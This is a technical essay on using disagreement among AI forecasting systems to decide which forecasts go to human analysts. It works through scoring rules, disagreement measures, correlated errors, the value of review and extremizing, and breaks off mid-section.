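# Disagreement among AI forecasters as a trigger for human review

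## What is proposed, and the measures needed to judge it

An AI forecaster is a system, usually a language model with a search tool, that gives a probability for a future event, such as whether a central bank will cut its interest rate by June. Mantic, a company that builds such systems, reported in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) that the best of them now rival the top humans in a major tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. An organisation can put the same question to several AI forecasters, but if it has many questions, it will soon have more forecasts than its staff can read. Disagreement-triggered review is a rule for choosing which questions staff examine. The organisation accepts the forecasters' combined probability unless their forecasts differ by more than a set amount, in which case a person examines the question.

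The rule works only if disagreement is a sign of error and a person can do something about the error once it is found. Either condition could hold without the other.

### The procedure

Suppose a foreign ministry wants to know whether two governments will sign a ceasefire before 1 March, and asks five AI forecasters, each working alone. In Mantic's design, search agents collect news and background on the question, then a language model reasons over a prompt containing a summary of their findings and produces a probability. The five forecasts are 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 75%.

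It matters that the forecasters work alone. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) measured how much a language model's forecast could improve an existing probability from a prediction market, a crowd of human forecasters or a statistical model. When the model saw that probability before answering, the possible improvement fell by about half. Forecasters that saw one another's numbers would presumably also move closer together, and the spread would shrink even though none of them had learned anything about the ceasefire.

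The ministry's software next computes an aggregate forecast, a single probability that represents all five. The mean is 30% and the median, the middle value, is 20%. They differ because the 75% forecast pulls up the mean. If that forecast were 95%, the mean would rise to 34% and the median would not change. Metaculus publishes a median of its users' forecasts, while *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, 2026) uses a weighted mean. The better systems normally combine forecasts in some way. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus results and related analyses, reports that 86% of Fall 2025 winners did so. One reason is that a single run of a language model is erratic. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the performance of single forecasts varies greatly, even when averaged over 1,610 questions.

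The spread of the five probabilities, measured by their standard deviation (roughly their typical distance from the mean), is 23 percentage points. This exceeds the ministry's threshold of 15 points, so the question goes to an analyst. The analyst reads the five chains of reasoning, finds that the 75% forecast relied on a misreading of a report about a prisoner exchange, and enters a forecast of 15%. If the fifth forecaster had answered 25%, the spread would have been 7 points and the mean of 20% would have gone out without review. In practice, the ministry would probably choose its threshold based on how many questions its analysts can handle in a week.

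This procedure does not flag a wrong forecast if all five agree on it, and Aitchison and colleagues found that the predictions of many leading models are highly correlated. Extremizing, which pushes the aggregate forecast closer to 0 or 1, is also a possible remedy for wide disagreement and needs no analyst.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If the governments do not sign, the mean of 30% scores 0.09 and the analyst's 15% scores about 0.02. If they do sign, the scores are 0.49 and 0.72, so the review has made the score worse.

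The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is never above zero and higher is better. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, they score −0.01 and −0.001, and if it does not, they score −4.6 and −6.9. The Brier scores for those two misses are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. Both scores are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best average result by stating the probability it believes. Metaculus rescales the log score into a baseline score, on which a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. An 80% forecast scores 68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not.

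Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 140 of 200 events given a 70% chance should happen. Calibration is usually summarized by expected calibration error, which sorts forecasts into bins, compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps. A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested models on 965 questions, of which 28.5% resolved Yes. Someone who answered 28.5% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.204, while their best model scored 0.165 (lower is better). *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that a lower calibration error does not imply a lower Brier score. In Turtel and colleagues' results, the model trained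 on the log score had the lowest calibration error, but its Brier score was very slightly worse than that of the model trained on the Brier score.

Some of any forecast's error is beyond anyone's reach. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, separate uncertainty that comes from a model's lack of knowledge, which more knowledge would reduce, from randomness in the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The Brier score splits along the same line. If the true probability of an event is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

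q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

and only the squared term is reducible. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), two forecasters of one event have expected scores of 0.24 and 0.40. An event with a true probability of 60% would produce both numbers: a forecaster who states exactly 60% still expects 0.24, and one who states 100% expects 0.40. A reviewer could save the overconfident forecaster 0.16 and could save the other nothing.

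### Three measures of disagreement

The standard deviation of the probabilities is the simplest measure, and economists have long applied it to surveys of human experts. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) computes it for forecasters in a European Central Bank survey. However, it can miss important disagreements near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 1% and 5% have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as forecasts of 48% and 52%, and no reasonable threshold would flag either pair, even though an insurer would charge five times the premium for a 5% risk as for a 1% risk.

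Log odds correct for this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Taking the logarithm turns equal ratios of odds into equal distances. On this scale, 1% and 5% have a standard deviation of 0.83, which is ten times that of 48% and 52% and about the same as that of 30% and 70%. But log odds can exaggerate differences between very low probabilities. Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% have a standard deviation of 1.16, slightly more than the five ceasefire forecasts, yet few ministries would want an analyst to spend a morning reviewing that difference.

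Mantic proposes measuring disagreement by the spread of forecasters' peer scores, in expectation over the possible outcomes. Metaculus ranks forecasters by peer score, which compares each one with the others on the same question. These scores can be calculated for each possible outcome before the actual outcome is known. The more the forecasters disagree, the more the outcome affects who wins. For forecasts of 1% and 5%, the baseline scores would be −564 and −332 if the event happened, each 116 points from their average, and 99 and 93 if it did not, each 3 points from their average. If the event is given a probability of 3%, the mean of the two forecasts, the expected variance corresponds to a spread of about 20 points. Unlike the log-odds measure, this one gives less weight to disagreement about an outcome that everyone thinks improbable. It also extends to numerical and multiple-choice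 questions.

The table applies all three to the same forecasts, with outcomes weighted by the mean forecast in the last column.

| Forecasts | Standard deviation of probabilities | Standard deviation of log odds | Spread in score points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48%, 52% | 2 points | 0.08 | 6 |
| 1%, 5% | 2 points | 0.83 | 20 |
| 30%, 70% | 20 points | 0.85 | 61 |
| 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 75% | 23 points | 1.14 | 79 |

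The choice of disagreement measure should probably depend on which score the organisation cares about. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 1% rather than 5% makes little difference whether or not the event happens, so comparing raw probabilities is good enough. The same gap can make a large difference under the log score, and a trigger based on raw probabilities will miss it.

### Finding errors and repairing them

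An evaluator can use a file of resolved questions to test whether forecasts with more disagreement have larger errors, without involving a human reviewer. To test whether human review improves the flagged forecasts, people have to forecast the flagged questions before the outcomes are known, and the evaluator has to compare the scores of these human forecasts with those of the aggregates they replaced.

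Ranking answers well by their risk of error doesn't establish which ones are worth reviewing. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. One queue put the answers most likely to be wrong first. Another also took into account how easily a reviewer could correct each answer and how serious the mistake was. Reviewing in either order caught almost the same number of wrong answers, close to the maximum possible with 144 reviews. But the queue ordered by risk alone led to about 43 repairs, and the other led to about 102. The study used fixed rules in place of reviewers, and the researchers decided in advance which types of error a reviewer could repair, so the size of the gap means little for forecasting. The same problem does apply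 there, because a question whose uncertainty is nearly all irreducible may well be at the front of a queue ordered by expected error, even though review could do little to improve the forecast.

Review can also make answers less accurate. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a test in which a small question-answering model passed its least confident 10% of answers to a larger general-purpose model. For one version of the small model, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.9% because the larger model was weaker at that task. For another version, accuracy rose slightly. Similarly, a human analyst who knows less about a ceasefire than five AI forecasters with search tools could make their forecast less accurate.

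Even so, a reviewer can be useful without being the better forecaster. Tiwari and colleagues distinguish replacing a forecast from correcting it. Across 4,974 resolved questions, their best single language model had a Brier score about 25% worse than the existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models, yet a weighted combination that included the language models improved on those forecasts by 3.35%. The models' value as a correction depended on whether they tended to deviate toward the truth. The size of a deviation is not enough to judge this, since a 15-point gap between a market at 70% and a model at 55% could reflect either relevant information or an error in the model's forecast. Likewise, an analyst's forecast may be worth more as an adjustment to the aggregate than as a substitute for it.

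### The selective curve and the baseline to beat

An evaluator can test how well a trigger ranks errors by sorting resolved questions by the trigger's measure, removing the most suspect first, and plotting the average error of the machine's forecasts on the remaining questions against the share sent for review. This plot is the selective curve. Machine-learning researchers plot the same average error against the share of questions the machine keeps and call it a risk–coverage curve.

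Take 100 questions on which the aggregate has an average Brier score of 0.15. Sending 20 random questions to review leaves the other 80 at about 0.15, so the curve is flat. If the trigger picks out 20 questions that average 0.27, the remaining 80 average 0.12, and the curve falls. The organisation still has to answer all 100. If its analysts also score 0.27 on those 20, the overall average is still 0.15, no better than without review. If they score 0.22, the overall average drops to 0.14, and if they score 0.30, it rises to 0.156. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, therefore counts the results of human review as part of the system's performance.

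The shape of the curve matters as well as its general slope, because a ministry with few analysts can review only the most suspect questions and so uses only that part of the curve. Dai and colleagues plotted the Brier score against two signals of uncertainty from a single model. The model's stated confidence was nearly useless. The variance across its repeated answers did better, but it discriminated less well among the most uncertain questions, which are the ones a trigger would select for review.

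A falling curve is still weak evidence that disagreement is a useful trigger, because a much simpler rule also produces one. If an aggregate forecast of *p* is well calibrated, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.03 at 3%, 0.21 at 30%, and a maximum of 0.25 at 50%. Sending the aggregates nearest 50% to review therefore selects the forecasts with the highest expected error without measuring spread, and any disagreement trigger has to beat this baseline.

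The comparison takes some care because spread and closeness to 50% tend to go together. Forecasts that average 3% cannot have a standard deviation above about 17 points, while forecasts of 5% and 95% average exactly 50%. A trigger based on raw spread will therefore reproduce much of the baseline's curve even if disagreement carries no information of its own. A fair test compares disputed and undisputed questions with the same aggregate, such as 30%, to see whether the disputed ones score worse. This test cannot show a difference at exactly 50%, where the aggregate's Brier score is 0.25 whatever the outcome. Five forecasters who all answer 50% and five who answer 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90% get the same score for their mean. The reason to review the disputed question and not the other would be that an analyst might be able to reduce its score by more.

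## What the mathematics says disagreement can reveal

If three forecasters give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, at most one of them has its true probability right. This is certain before the outcome is known, even without a record of past questions. But the spread alone is not enough to determine whether the aggregate of 70% is wrong.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an identity that links disagreement to error. Let *a* be the mean of the forecasts, *pᵢ* the forecast of member *i*, and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. Each member's error is the aggregate's error plus the member's distance from the aggregate:

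pᵢ − y = (a − y) + (pᵢ − a)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term, 2(a − y)(pᵢ − a), averages to zero because the members' distances from their own mean cancel out. This leaves

average of (pᵢ − y)² = (a − y)² + average of (pᵢ − a)²

The left side is the members' average Brier score. The right side is the aggregate's Brier score plus the variance of the forecasts, the square of their standard deviation, which Krogh and Vedelsby called the ambiguity. Spread, in what follows, is this variance. For 50%, 70% and 90% the numbers are these:

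| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Members' Brier scores | 0.25, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.49, 0.81 |
| Members' average | 0.117 | 0.517 |
| Aggregate's Brier score | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Spread | 0.027 | 0.027 |

An organisation can calculate the spread as soon as the forecasts arrive, and it is 0.027 whatever the outcome. The aggregate's score will be either 0.09 or 0.49, and the organisation cannot tell which from the spread.

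Since a squared error is never negative, the members' average error cannot be smaller than the spread. Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out that a large spread therefore always means a large average error, but the average error can also be large when the spread is small. The guarantee is less informative for yes-or-no events because they usually involve some randomness, whereas Krogh and Vedelsby's target was a function without any. In the example, the members' average error is at least 0.117 whether or not the event happens, which is more than four times the spread.

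The algebra works equally well with the true probability *q* in place of the outcome, and then it counts only reducible error:

average of (pᵢ − q)² = (a − q)² + spread

So the three forecasters have an average reducible error of at least 0.027, whatever the true probability is. The aggregate's reducible error is zero if the true probability is 70% and 0.09 if it is 40%, but the spread is 0.027 in both cases.

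On this reading, the spread is the amount by which averaging has already reduced the error. A ministry that picked one of the three forecasts at random would expect a Brier score 0.027 worse than if it took the mean, which requires no analyst. Krogh and Vedelsby therefore encouraged disagreement ("We want the networks to disagree!"), so long as it did not make the individual networks worse. Aitchison and colleagues used the identity to explain a result from 113 Metaculus questions. Dropping the model Grok 4 from their best team of forecasters lowered the team's baseline score by about 1.7 points, far more than dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others'.

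Economists have drawn almost the opposite lesson from the same equation. *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* (Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, 2021) argues that a policymaker should regard the uncertainty of a combined forecast as that of a typical forecaster drawn at random from the pool. Disagreement then adds to uncertainty by definition. That seems reasonable for someone interested in a typical expert's possible error, but a ministry that acts on the mean forecast needs to know how far off the mean may be.

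The identity holds for means, including a weighted mean like Mantic's if the spread uses the same weights, but not for medians. A version also holds for the log score, as Aitchison and colleagues note, but the gain is independent of the outcome only if one averages log odds rather than probabilities. Averaging the log odds of 50%, 70% and 90% gives 73%, which beats the members' average log score by 0.076 whether or not the event happens. The ordinary mean, 70%, beats that average score by 0.028 if the event happens and by 0.196 if it does not.

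### Shared errors

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that the ambiguity decomposition is equivalent to the bias-variance decomposition applied to a fixed set of models. The aggregate's error takes the place of bias, and its size depends on how far the forecasters err in the same direction.

Suppose that over many questions every forecaster's errors average zero and have variance *s*, and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation *r*. Each error is then the sum of a shared part, the same for every forecaster on a given question, with variance *sr*, and a private part, independent for each forecaster, with variance *s*(1 − *r*). Averaging *M* forecasts leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the private part by *M*. The variance of the aggregate's error is therefore

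s(r + (1 − r)/M)

while the expected spread is

s(1 − r)

The second formula assumes the sum of squared distances is divided by *M* − 1, the usual correction for small groups. Dividing by *M* instead, as in the ambiguity decomposition, multiplies the expected spread by (*M* − 1)/*M*. The expected spread and the aggregate's error variance then add up to exactly *s*.

The correlation makes a great difference to both quantities. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three language models and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. For three forecasters, the model yields:

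| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the aggregate's error | 0.47s | 0.85s |
| Expected spread | 0.80s | 0.23s |
| Effective number of forecasters | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Highest possible effective number | 5 | 1.3 |

From the first column to the second, the aggregate's error variance rises by 81% while the spread falls by 71%, so an organisation that took agreement as a sign of quality would choose the worse group.

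A panel's effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters whose mean would have the same error variance as the panel's mean. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For *M* forecasters whose errors all have the same pairwise correlation *r*, the effective number is *M*/(1 + (*M* − 1)*r*), the formula that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies to panels of language models. This number cannot exceed 1/*r*, regardless of the panel's size, and *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for experts who state probabilities. At a correlation of 0.77, thirty forecasters are equivalent to about 1.29 independent ones, and three are equivalent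 to about 1.18.

A trigger based on spread misses any error that all the forecasts share, because spread depends only on the differences between forecasts, and a shared error cancels out when one is subtracted from another. Suppose all five ceasefire forecasters had relied on the same mistaken report, which made each forecast 10 points too high. The mean would be 40% instead of 30%, but the standard deviation would still be 23 points.

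Combining the forecasts differently does not help either. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, point out that an error common to all the answers passes unchanged through the mean, the median, the trimmed mean and any other rule whose result shifts when all its inputs shift together. They tested this on 2.51 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized open models to questions that require a rough numerical estimate. In teams made up of copies of one model, the error shared by all the model's answers to a question accounted for about 91% of the variance, and averaging thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by only 1.7%. After adjusting for the question and the run, teammates' errors were practically uncorrelated, so the copies were as independent as they could be apart from the error they shared. Three rounds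 of debate reduced the spread within teams by 93% but left the shared error as it was, so a trigger applied after the debate would have flagged far fewer questions even though the answers had almost not improved.

Shared evidence is one source of shared error. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, describe a prediction-market question on which AI forecasters with identical documents all relied on the same misleading one and ended with a Brier score of 0.46. When the researchers gave each forecaster some documents of its own, one of them kept an independent reading, its argument persuaded the others, and the score was 0.07. In their model, a share *w* of each forecaster's error comes from public evidence and the rest from private evidence. If the two kinds are equally variable and private errors are independent, the error correlation is

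w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

which is 1 if all the evidence is public, 0.84 at 70% and 0.5 at 50%. The ministry's forecasters search alone, but five searches about the same ceasefire may well return the same wire story.

Spiro's correlation overstates how much error a reviewer could remove. It compares forecasts with outcomes, so it includes the randomness of the events, which all forecasters share. Two forecasters who stated the exact true probability every time would have an error correlation of 1. If half of *s* were irreducible, a measured correlation of 0.77 would correspond to a correlation of 0.54 between the reducible errors. The shared error therefore includes both bad luck, which no analyst can remove, and common mistakes, which an analyst with other sources might correct.

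### When spread can predict the aggregate's error

Private errors produce spread, but that does not guarantee a useful trigger. If errors follow a normal distribution and every question has the same *s* and *r*, the spread on a question is independent of the aggregate's error on it. A ministry that sorted its questions by spread would find the same average error at both ends of the list. A trigger can work only if some questions produce more private error than others and the aggregate's error is also larger on those questions.

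How much larger the aggregate's error is on disputed questions than on quiet ones depends mostly on the part of the error that the forecasters share. Suppose three forecasters each have a private error variance of 0.04 on disputed questions and 0.01 on quiet ones. If the shared part is 0.04 on both, the aggregate's reducible error is 0.053 on disputed questions and 0.043 on quiet ones, so four times the spread comes with only 23% more error. If the shared part is 0.04 on disputed questions and 0.01 on quiet ones, the errors are 0.053 and 0.013, and spread is an excellent guide to error. The shared part could also be larger on the quiet questions, for instance because every forecaster relies on the same confident but mistaken source. The trigger might then send the better forecasts to the analyst and let the worse ones through.

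The algebra is compatible with all of these cases, so data must show which one applies. In a small, favourable example, Krogh and Vedelsby trained five neural networks to reproduce a square wave, a function that jumps between two values, and found that spread and error rose and fell together fairly closely. They then chose each new training example from 800 random candidates, taking the one with the largest spread. The networks learned faster than with randomly chosen examples. This closely resembles a review trigger, except that each selected example came with the correct answer, whereas an analyst who reviews a ceasefire question can supply only another forecast.

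### Is disagreement the reducible part of uncertainty?

There is a more ambitious argument for the trigger, which is that disagreement measures precisely the uncertainty that more knowledge would remove. It rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that for a probability *p* equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Entropy is 1 bit at 50% and falls to 0 at either extreme. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the standard decomposition for a group of models:

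entropy of the mean forecast = average entropy of the members + mutual information

Mutual information is zero if all members agree and grows as they diverge. The members' average entropy is usually interpreted as irreducible uncertainty, because it would remain even if one knew which member was right. Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty that this knowledge would remove on average.

Compare forecasts of 10% and 90% with two forecasts of 50%. Both pairs have a mean of 50% and a total entropy of 1 bit. For the first pair, the members' average entropy is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53. For the second, the members' entropy accounts for the whole bit. The Brier score splits in the same way, since

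a(1 − a) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + spread

which comes to 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16 for the first pair and 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 for the second. The rule of reviewing the aggregates nearest 50% treats both pairs alike, whereas a disagreement trigger flags only the first.

The first pair's expected error is more reducible if one of the two forecasters is right and an analyst can find out which. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, depending on whether a reported deal between the governments is genuine. If the analyst can check the report, the expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a reduction equal to the spread.

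But an analyst who is unsure which forecast is right can worsen the expected score by choosing one. Choosing the wrong forecast adds 0.8², or 0.64, to the expected score, while staying at 50% adds 0.4², or 0.16. An analyst who chooses one forecast must therefore be right at least three times out of four to do as well as the mean, and the same threshold applies to any two forecasts that are equally likely to be right. An analyst who is right 60% of the time would do better to move the aggregate from 50% to 58%, which improves the expected score by about 0.006.

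If both forecasters are wrong, review may not improve the aggregate forecast at all. Each may have seen half the evidence and drawn too strong a conclusion from it, and the full evidence may point to 50%, where the aggregate already is. If the two forecasts come from separate runs of one model on the same documents, a few more runs would steady the average more cheaply than an analyst could. The case for review is strongest when the forecasters disagree about something a person can check, such as a fact or the meaning of the question's terms.

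Much of the uncertainty behind the two forecasts of 50% may be reducible, even though they agree. If both forecasters missed a published document that settles the question, an analyst who finds it eliminates the full 0.25. The forecasts would be the same if the event were a coin toss, but then nobody could reduce the 0.25 at all.

Wimmer and colleagues make a similar objection in general terms. A group whose members split evenly between forecasts of 0% and 100% has the highest possible mutual information, 1 bit. A group whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the usual way to represent complete ignorance, has only 0.28 bits. Mutual information therefore measures how far the members diverge, and it can be low when they have little knowledge of the answer. Wimmer and colleagues add that ensembles of neural networks seldom have more than ten members, so they will miss some plausible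 views.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the experiments available. A ministry, for example, might be able to call its embassy, and the call could settle a question on which all five forecasters agree. A calculation from the five probabilities alone cannot account for that possibility.

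Mutual information may still be a better signal than total entropy, though both are imperfect. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats mutual information as an estimate of reducible uncertainty and finds that it tends to be worse than total entropy at estimating how much a model's predictions would improve in the long run. But it did better when researchers used it to choose which examples to label next. This modestly supports using disagreement rather than closeness to 50% as the signal, although, as with the square wave, a label gives the model the answer.

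### The value of review

The value of review to an organisation is

number of flagged questions × average drop in expected loss − cost of the reviews

With Brier scores, the expected drop in score from reviewing one question is (*a* − *q*)² − (*h* − *q*)², where *a* is the aggregate forecast, *h* is the forecast after review, and *q* is the true probability of the event. The irreducible error is the same before and after review, so it cancels. Disagreement can be informative about the first term, which is the aggregate's reducible error, but the second term depends on the analyst.

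Research on "learning to defer", the problem of when a machine should pass a decision to a person, accounts for both the machine's loss and the cost of using an expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) adds the machine's loss on the cases it keeps to the expert's cost on the cases it hands over. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), that cost can consist of a fixed amount plus a penalty for the expert's own mistakes. The resulting rule, as stated in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), is to refer a case only if the machine's expected loss exceeds the cost of review, including the expected cost of reviewer error. With a budget for *k* reviews, one refers the *k* cases with the largest expected savings, or fewer if reviewing the rest would save nothing. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework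 for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) likewise ranks cases by the difference between machine loss and human loss. Ranking cases by the spread of the forecasts could produce a considerably different order from ranking them by expected savings.

One reason is that a person is most useful where the AI forecasters share their errors. Suppose two ministries each have three AI forecasters, whose reducible errors have the same variance *s* but a correlation of 0.2 in one ministry and 0.77 in the other. Each ministry also has an analyst who is as accurate as a single AI forecaster but whose errors are independent of the AI forecasters' errors. Each combines the analyst's forecast with the aggregate, using the weights that minimize error variance. The analyst lowers that variance by 0.15*s* in the first ministry and by 0.39*s* in the second. The second ministry gets more than twice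 the benefit, but its forecasters show less than a third of the spread, so with the same disagreement threshold it would consult its analyst less often. An analyst who reads the forecasters' reasoning and adopts their assumptions would lose much of this advantage.

The following figures are illustrative. A trigger flags 50 questions a month, each review costs €150, and the ministry values an improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score of one question at €100. If review lowers the average score on the flagged questions from 0.24 to 0.20, the improvement is worth €20,000 and the reviews cost €7,500, for a net gain of €12,500. If review lowers the average only to 0.23, the improvement is worth €5,000 and the ministry loses €2,500, even though its forecasts got better. If the analysts make the forecasts slightly worse, at 0.25, the ministry loses €12,500. It breaks even at an average improvement of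 0.015 per question. Only experiments can show whether people can achieve that on questions where good AI forecasters disagree.

Some reviews can also lose money even when the total is positive. In the profitable case, suppose that the 20 most disputed questions improved by 0.085 each and the other 30 by 0.01. Reviewing the first 20 gains €14,000 and reviewing the rest loses €1,500, so the ministry should raise its threshold. The cost per review may also vary from €150. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies referrals from a language model to a limited number of experts, makes the cost of each referral depend on the state of the queue. For example, an analyst with 30 other forecasts to review first may not reach a ceasefire forecast until after the governments have signed.

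## When forecasts should be pushed toward 0 or 1 instead of sent for review

Arithmetic can correct some forecasts that a disagreement trigger would pass without review. Suppose two AI forecasters start from a 50% chance that two governments will sign a ceasefire, and each then finds evidence that raises its forecast to 70%. The mean forecast is 70% and the spread is zero. If both read the same article, 70% is right. If they found separate pieces of evidence that are independent given the outcome, 70% is too low. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise the odds from 1 to 1 to 49 to 9, a probability of about 84.5%.

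An analyst could work out how far to push the forecast toward 0 or 1 by reading both forecasters' reasoning. A formula could do this without human review, but only if someone knows that the forecasters used separate evidence.

### Why averages are often too timid

Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons in 2014 for making an average forecast more extreme, one of which is that each forecaster lacks some of the information others have. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes a passage in which they imagine forecasters who all say 60% based on different information, and argue that someone who knew all of it would have "a right to much higher confidence". A sensible forecaster stays closer to 50% because others may know things that it does not. Averaging keeps that caution even though the group has more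 information than any of its members.

The other reason is the shape of the probability scale. Suppose the right odds are 19 to 1, or 95%, and two forecasters misjudge them by a factor of five in opposite directions. Their forecasts are 99% and 79%, which average 89%. This average is too low because the probability scale has little room above 95% and plenty below it. Averaging the log odds instead cancels the errors and gives 95%, but it doesn't correct for missing information, since the two forecasters at 70% get 70% on either scale.

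Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, make a more general claim. A weighted average of forecasts that differ is always sub-optimal, they show, and needs moving away from the base rate, the overall frequency of such events. A short calculation indicates how far. If every forecaster is calibrated, averaging leaves the forecasts' covariance with the outcomes unchanged but lowers their variance across questions by the average spread. The aggregate therefore varies too little from one question to the next, and the best straight-line correction multiplies its distance from the base rate by

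1 + (average spread) / (variance of the aggregate across questions)

Suppose the aggregates have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, and the forecasts on a single question typically have a standard deviation of 15 points. The multiplier is then 1 + 15²/25², or 1.36. If the base rate is 50%, an aggregate of 70% moves from 20 points above the base rate to about 27, which makes it 77%. So for calibrated forecasters, a larger average spread among forecasts on the same question is a reason to push the aggregate further.

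The usual formula for the push works on log odds. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derived an aggregator with a single parameter, *a*:

log odds of the aggregate = a × (mean of the forecasters' log odds)

At *a* = 1, the formula gives the plain mean of the log odds. A larger value moves the aggregate away from 50%, and a smaller one moves it closer. The formula is hard to overfit because it has only one parameter, but someone still has to choose its value, and the right value depends on how much the forecasters know in common.

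### How overlapping information sets the size of the push

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates the problem with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one of the coins, and two forecasters each see a flip of it come up heads. Each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The best aggregate is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. Because the forecasts are identical in both cases, it is impossible to tell from them alone which aggregate is right.

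Their partial-information model makes the overlap explicit. It represents everything that bears on the event as a pool of small pieces of evidence, some for and some against, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of only some of the pieces. In the symmetric version, every forecaster uses a share *δ* of the pool, and any two of them have a proportion *λ* of their evidence in common. The best combination of *N* forecasts then multiplies their average by

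γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

The multiplication happens on the probit scale, which converts a probability into a distance along a normal curve and behaves much like log odds. *γ* has the same form as the effective number of forecasters in the previous section, except that overlap replaces error correlation.

If two forecasters each give 70% and each use 30% of the pool, the best aggregate is 92% when their evidence doesn't overlap, 77% when they have half of it in common, and 70% when they have all of it in common. The 92% is higher than the 84.5% in the ceasefire example because the model's pieces of evidence are fully independent. In the ceasefire example they are independent only given the outcome, so they would tend to point the same way anyway, which makes their agreement less informative.

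The researchers tested the symmetric version on 44 superforecasters, the top 1% of participants in the Good Judgment Project, a team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The data covered 123 events, 23 of which happened, with an average of 24 forecasts per event. The simple mean had a Brier score of 0.132, compared with 0.128 for the mean of log odds and 0.123 for the partial-information aggregate. This is modest evidence because there were only 123 events, but the method didn't learn from any outcomes. It estimated *δ* and *λ* for each event from that event's forecasts alone, assuming that well-informed forecasters are further from 50% and that forecasters who share a lot of information give similar numbers.

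Under this method, a wide spread is a sign that the forecasters know different things, which justifies pushing the aggregate closer to 0 or 1. A ministry using the disagreement trigger would instead consider the same question doubtful and hold it for human review.

Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremizing to increase with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity, and to decrease with collaboration, shared resources and the difficulty of the problem. They note that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs very little extremizing, because the members work together and already know most of what the others know. AI forecasters that run similar searches and learned from similar text may also need little, even if they never communicate.

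### Where the factor √3 comes from

AI forecasting systems have adopted √3 (about 1.73) as a ready-made value for *a*. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) derived this number for a different quantity.

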